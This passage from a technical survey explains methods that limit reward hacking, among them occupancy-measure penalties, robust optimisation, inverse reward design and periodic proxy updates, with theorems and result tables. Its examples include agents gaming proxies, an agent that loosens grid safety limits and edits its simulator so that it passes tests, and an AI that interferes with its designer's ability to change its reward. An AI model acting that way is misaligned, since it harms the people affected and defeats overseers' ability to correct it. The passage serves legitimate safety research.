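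To state the guarantee, rescale the occupancy measures so that each adds up to 1, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. If a new policy gains g under the proxy, its gain under the true reward is at least

(g − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's frequency for each state-action pair by the base policy's, averaging this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtracting 1.

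The bound holds because the standardised proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A new policy can raise the expected remainder by at most √χ², so the rest of its proxy gain must come from the true reward. For example, if ρ = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the true return rises by at least 0.19 standard deviations.

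The theorem applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. If the base policy in the warehouse never takes parcels down, the proxy is exactly right about everything that policy does, so ρ = 1 and the formula requires no penalty. Only the theorem's condition on the new policy then excludes the looping robot, because that robot takes parcels down.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that maximises proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². Language model training usually penalises changes in action probabilities instead, but this penalty can stay small even when there are large changes in where the agent ends up. An agent that has a 1% chance per step of passing through a one-way door has a 63% chance of being on the other side after 100 steps. In the blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took the patient's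 glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single response, however, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

The method was tested in five environments. The table shows each method's median true reward at its best penalty strength. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

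| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

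Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy, while every policy trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy did better. The penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the epidemic simulation. The epidemic proxy leaves out the political downside of lockdowns, and staying near the base policy doesn't supply that information.

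These results make the penalties look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. The "true" reward for the language model was a larger reward model, and they didn't train on it directly because enough optimisation could exploit it too.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

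Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the same definition of a proxy but consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with it. They look for the policy with the best return under the least favourable of these rewards. On the same scale as before, the worst-case gain of a policy is

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. For ρ = 0.8 and g = 1, the two compare as follows:

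| Distance χ² | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both formulas are positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so they certify the same policies as improvements. The newer formula can still lead to a different choice among those policies.

Both methods train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use it to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state. Liu and colleagues also found in their experiments that the original version of the older method trained this network too little, so the agent still entered states that the base policy never visits. Training the network more improved the older method's worst-case results, but the new method still did better.

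The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was trained to optimise the same worst-case return that the researchers used to judge it. When calculating worst-case returns, they also excluded runs that entered states unknown to the base policy, and they reported separately how often runs entered such states. On the true reward, the new method was competitive with the old one but not clearly better.

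Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose ρ. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. In another version of the method, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which excludes implausible worst cases. This helped when the list of features was right, but the advantage shrank when they judged the policies on features missing from the list.

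### Some pressure is better than none

All these methods require choosing how much optimisation to allow. Marklund and colleagues prove that the best amount can be greater than zero, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent then shifts probability towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward, subject to a KL penalty, with a number λ setting the optimisation pressure.

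Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy that carries at most that much information and a pressure λ > 0 at which the agent does better than the starting policies.

In the proof, Marklund and colleagues build the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent random noise. By shrinking η, they can make the proxy carry as little information about the true reward as they like. As the optimisation pressure λ rises from zero, expected true reward initially increases at a rate equal to η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. If η is 0.01 and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate is 0.0004 per unit of pressure. The noise doesn't affect this rate, because on average it favours good and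 bad policies equally.

The theorem does not establish how much optimisation pressure is right, how large the benefit is, or when further pressure starts to do harm. It also concerns a proxy that the researchers constructed. A designer's actual proxy may have errors that favour bad policies, and then even slight pressure can lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in true reward in their experiments because they used a second reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. A designer needs a comparable check to find the peak in practice.

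### Reading the proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the agent treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on lawns and paths and never thinks about lava. The proxy reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive straight into it.

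A proxy that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests. The robot can therefore work out that its reward says nothing reliable about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this by assuming that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If r is the true reward, the probability that the designer chooses r̂ is proportional to

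exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that r̂ produces in training),

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into probabilities for each possible true reward. Two true rewards that agree about everything in the training environment remain as likely relative to each other as they were before.

The robot then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for a whole path, or comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point. Alice's robot takes a detour round the lava because some plausible rewards penalise lava heavily.

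The method would also help in the warehouse. The designer chose the proxy when the robot could not take parcels down, so two readings fit equally well. Either every shelving counts, or only the first shelving of each parcel counts. Looping with the first parcel is worth 50.25 on the first reading and 1 on the second. Shelving all ten parcels and stopping is worth 9.15 on both, so a robot that maximises its worst-case return shelves all ten. If it also considers that taking parcels down might be slightly bad, it then stops instead of looping.

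Caution is a drawback when the unfamiliar thing is good. If the new terrain were a paved shortcut, Alice's robot might avoid it for the same reason it avoids lava. The warehouse robot might not take a parcel down for a staff member who needs it.

The method also relies on strong assumptions. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out, the agent must know which proxies the designer could have chosen and how a proxy leads to behaviour. The true reward must be among the possibilities the agent considers. Exact calculation is usually impossible because the agent would have to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by treating the proxy's behaviour in training as a set of expert demonstrations, with β as the number of demonstrations.

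Inverse Reward Design tested its approach in small grid worlds. In one, two sensors that always agreed during training disagreed about some new cells, and the robot went to a target on which both agreed. The robot also avoided lava when it had no lava detector and had to reason from raw sensor readings. These tests show that the approach works in simple worlds with a known training environment, but they give little evidence about whether it would work for a language model whose designers can't list all the situations they had in mind.

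Disagreement between estimates is another possible sign that a reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several value estimates disagree or when annotators do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, so it offers no protection when everyone makes the same mistake, as when theme park visitors all forget how long they queued.

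### Holding attributes fixed and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies in their model of omitted attributes. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that the true reward is smooth and concave and that the constraint is smooth and convex. Roughly, as any attribute increases, each further increase adds less reward and uses more resources.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. The designer sets the proxy equal to the true reward with those attributes held at their current levels. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the true reward, so optimising the proxy can't do harm.

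Holding constant the attributes that the proxy reward omits may not help. Suppose a recommender starts with a chronological feed that scores 1 each on revenue and quality and 7 each on diversity and well-being, which uses all 100 units of resource. If diversity and well-being must stay at 7, the system has no resources left to improve revenue or quality, and the true reward stays at 16 when it could be 20. The system must also be able to hold constant many attributes that nobody has specified, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. Researchers have tried to do this approximately by penalising changes to the world in general.

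The other remedy is to let the designer replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy.

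At each check, the designer chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity (true reward gained per unit of resource) for the proxy. Theorem 3 guarantees that an efficient system then raises the true reward if it stays close enough to its current state. In the chronological feed, revenue and quality have seven times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so they belong in the proxy. As the system raises them equally, the true reward climbs to 20, where all four attributes equal 5 and have the same sensitivity, so the designer should then switch the system off.

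The checks must be frequent enough. Suppose the designer checks only each time revenue rises by 3. At a revenue of 4, the true reward is 19.7, and revenue and quality are still the most sensitive attributes, so the designer lets the system continue. At the next check, revenue is 7 and the true reward has fallen back to 16.

Updating can also stall. With room for two attributes in the proxy, the guarantee no longer holds when the three most sensitive attributes tie. This happens, for example, when three attributes equal 4 and the fourth is 7.2, which gives a true reward of 19.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies solves this problem. If the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, the robot holds all the others fixed, and the designer keeps updating the pair, the world converges to the best feasible state. This requires an efficient robot that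 can hold everything else fixed and a designer who always knows the sensitivities.

### Lost value or timely correction

Limiting optimisation restricts unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones. If one trusted plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 selects it at most once in ten million attempts on average. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can add. Less is lost when familiar behaviour is already good and modest improvements are enough, as in the traffic simulation.

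Revising the reward can preserve more of this value. Marklund and colleagues describe three ways to provide new information: the designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn about people's wishes from the environment. Their information bound covers only fixed rewards, so it doesn't rule out a safe agent whose reward is revised in these ways.

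Revising the reward works only if somebody notices each problem while it can still be corrected. A drop in the diversity of recommended videos is easy to see and reverse. However, the agent that loosens safety limits on an electricity grid and edits the simulator would pass its tests until the blackout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with the designer's ability to change its proxy, and the AI in Arbital's example eventually does interfere.

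The two approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses when used together. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the outcome depends on how far the robot can change the world between checks, so halving its speed helps as much as doubling the number of checks. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. In the shelving and sweeping example, training would pause at the edge of the polytope, and before it continued the designer would only need to say whether seven units of sweeping are worth more than three of shelving.
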